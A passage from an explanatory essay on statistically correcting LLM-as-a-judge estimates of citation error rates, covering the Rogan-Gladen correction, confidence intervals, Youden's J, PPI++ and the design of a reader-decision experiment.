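Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and adds a confidence interval. The developer has estimated the 85% and the 90% from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, so the interval has to allow for uncertainty in those figures as well as in the 30%. In the paper's simulations, this interval contained the true value about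 95% of the time, as it should. An interval calculated as if the judge's labels were correct almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

Suppose the judge has checked 2,000 citations and the calibration set contains 100 bad and 100 good ones. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 33%. Most of the width comes from the calibration set, so labelling more citations by hand would narrow the interval much more than having the judge check another 10,000, which would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the hand labelling between good and bad citations, which in this example gives roughly twice as many good ones as bad because good citations are more common.

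A developer with 200 human labels might not need the judge. If the experts labelled 200 randomly chosen citations and found 27% of them bad, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with about 7 with the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge gives the more precise estimate, assuming that it can check unlimited citations. If it is equally accurate on good and bad citations, it doesn't help at any error rate unless it is right more than about 85% of the time. At 90%, it helps only when the true share of bad citations is between 17% and 83%.

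Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. A judge may or may not be good enough for checking citations, and a developer can find out only by measuring it on that task. The entailment model in ALCE caught 82% of the sentences whose citations people had found insufficient, so it would be near the threshold at best.

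The correction also works for more than two labels. The developer replaces the two accuracy figures with a table of how often the judge gives each label for each true label, and inverts it as a matrix. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with six review scores, a judge that favoured the middle scores labelled 312 of 1,000 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction brought the estimate to 265. With five evidence labels, the developer needs enough calibration pairs for every label, and contradictions will again be the hardest to find. Merging labels would help, but merging "contradicts" with "silent" would repeat the fault in most of the benchmarks.

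### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator in the formula, 0.75 in the example, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad citations equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. For GPT-4 on the experts' questions in AttributionBench, J was about 0.18, so an error of one percentage point in the numerator would change the corrected rate by more than five percentage points.

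J also changes with the material. For GPT-4 without reasoning, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.69 across Li and colleagues' seven datasets, calculated from the error rates they report. A developer who measured a judge's J on short factual answers and used it to correct results for long technical reports would get a badly wrong correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison between two models. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 13 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same calibration data made Gemma appear 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's,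 so one set of accuracy figures for the judge couldn't describe both.

The judge may be less accurate on one version of an assistant than on another. A new version may write longer sentences or cite different kinds of sources, which could make its errors harder for the judge to catch. A developer comparing two versions should label a separate calibration set for each and compare the judge's accuracy on them before trusting any difference in the corrected rates.

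Fiedler generally had more success with a method called PPI++. It takes the average human label for one model's output and adjusts it by comparing the judge's average on all the output with its average on the labelled part. When the judge is poor, the method gives this adjustment little weight. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points, nearly three times the true figure.

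Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because methods such as PPI++ can be biased when the calibration set contains a different share of bad items from the full set. Fiedler objects that the older formula fails when the judge's accuracy differs between the two sets. Both are right about the weakness they describe, and a developer can largely avoid both problems by drawing the calibration set at random from the citations whose error rate is being measured. However, the developer can't safely reuse those labels for the next version of the assistant.

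Published evaluations often give too little information for readers to check any of this. Onweller and colleagues say they calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often it was right about good citations and how often it was right about bad ones. Without both figures, nobody can correct the published pass rates. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report both figures with intervals, state the size of the calibration set and whether the models shared it, and make a weaker claim when J is low.

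### Whether the marks help readers decide

A correct label may make no difference to readers. None of the five benchmarks measures what readers do with citations, and in most of the trust experiments described earlier, researchers asked people how much they believed an answer, not whether they made a better choice because of it.

A direct test would give readers decisions with known answers. For example, alignment researchers could read short reports on older experiments, some of which other teams later failed to repeat, and choose which method to build on. The developer would randomly assign each researcher one of three versions of the reports: one with plain citations, one with the assistant's own labels, including its mistakes, and one with labels corrected by experts. The researchers shouldn't know which experiments failed to replicate, so the developer may have to use obscure ones or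 change the names.

The main result would be the share of good decisions in each group. The developer should also compare how often readers rely on a claim when its citation has a false support mark and when the same citation has no label. A label that helps on average could still make people more confident in the cases where it is wrong. The developer should also measure time, since readers might reach the same decisions in half the time.

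The test would need about 290 independent decisions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% good decisions in one and 80% in the other. If each reader makes ten decisions, it would need more in total, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

Comparing three versions shows the developer what to fix. If only the corrected labels improve decisions, the assistant's mistakes are the problem, and more accurate labels should help. If neither set improves decisions, readers are probably ignoring or misunderstanding the labels, and the developer should change how the report presents its evidence before working further on accuracy.
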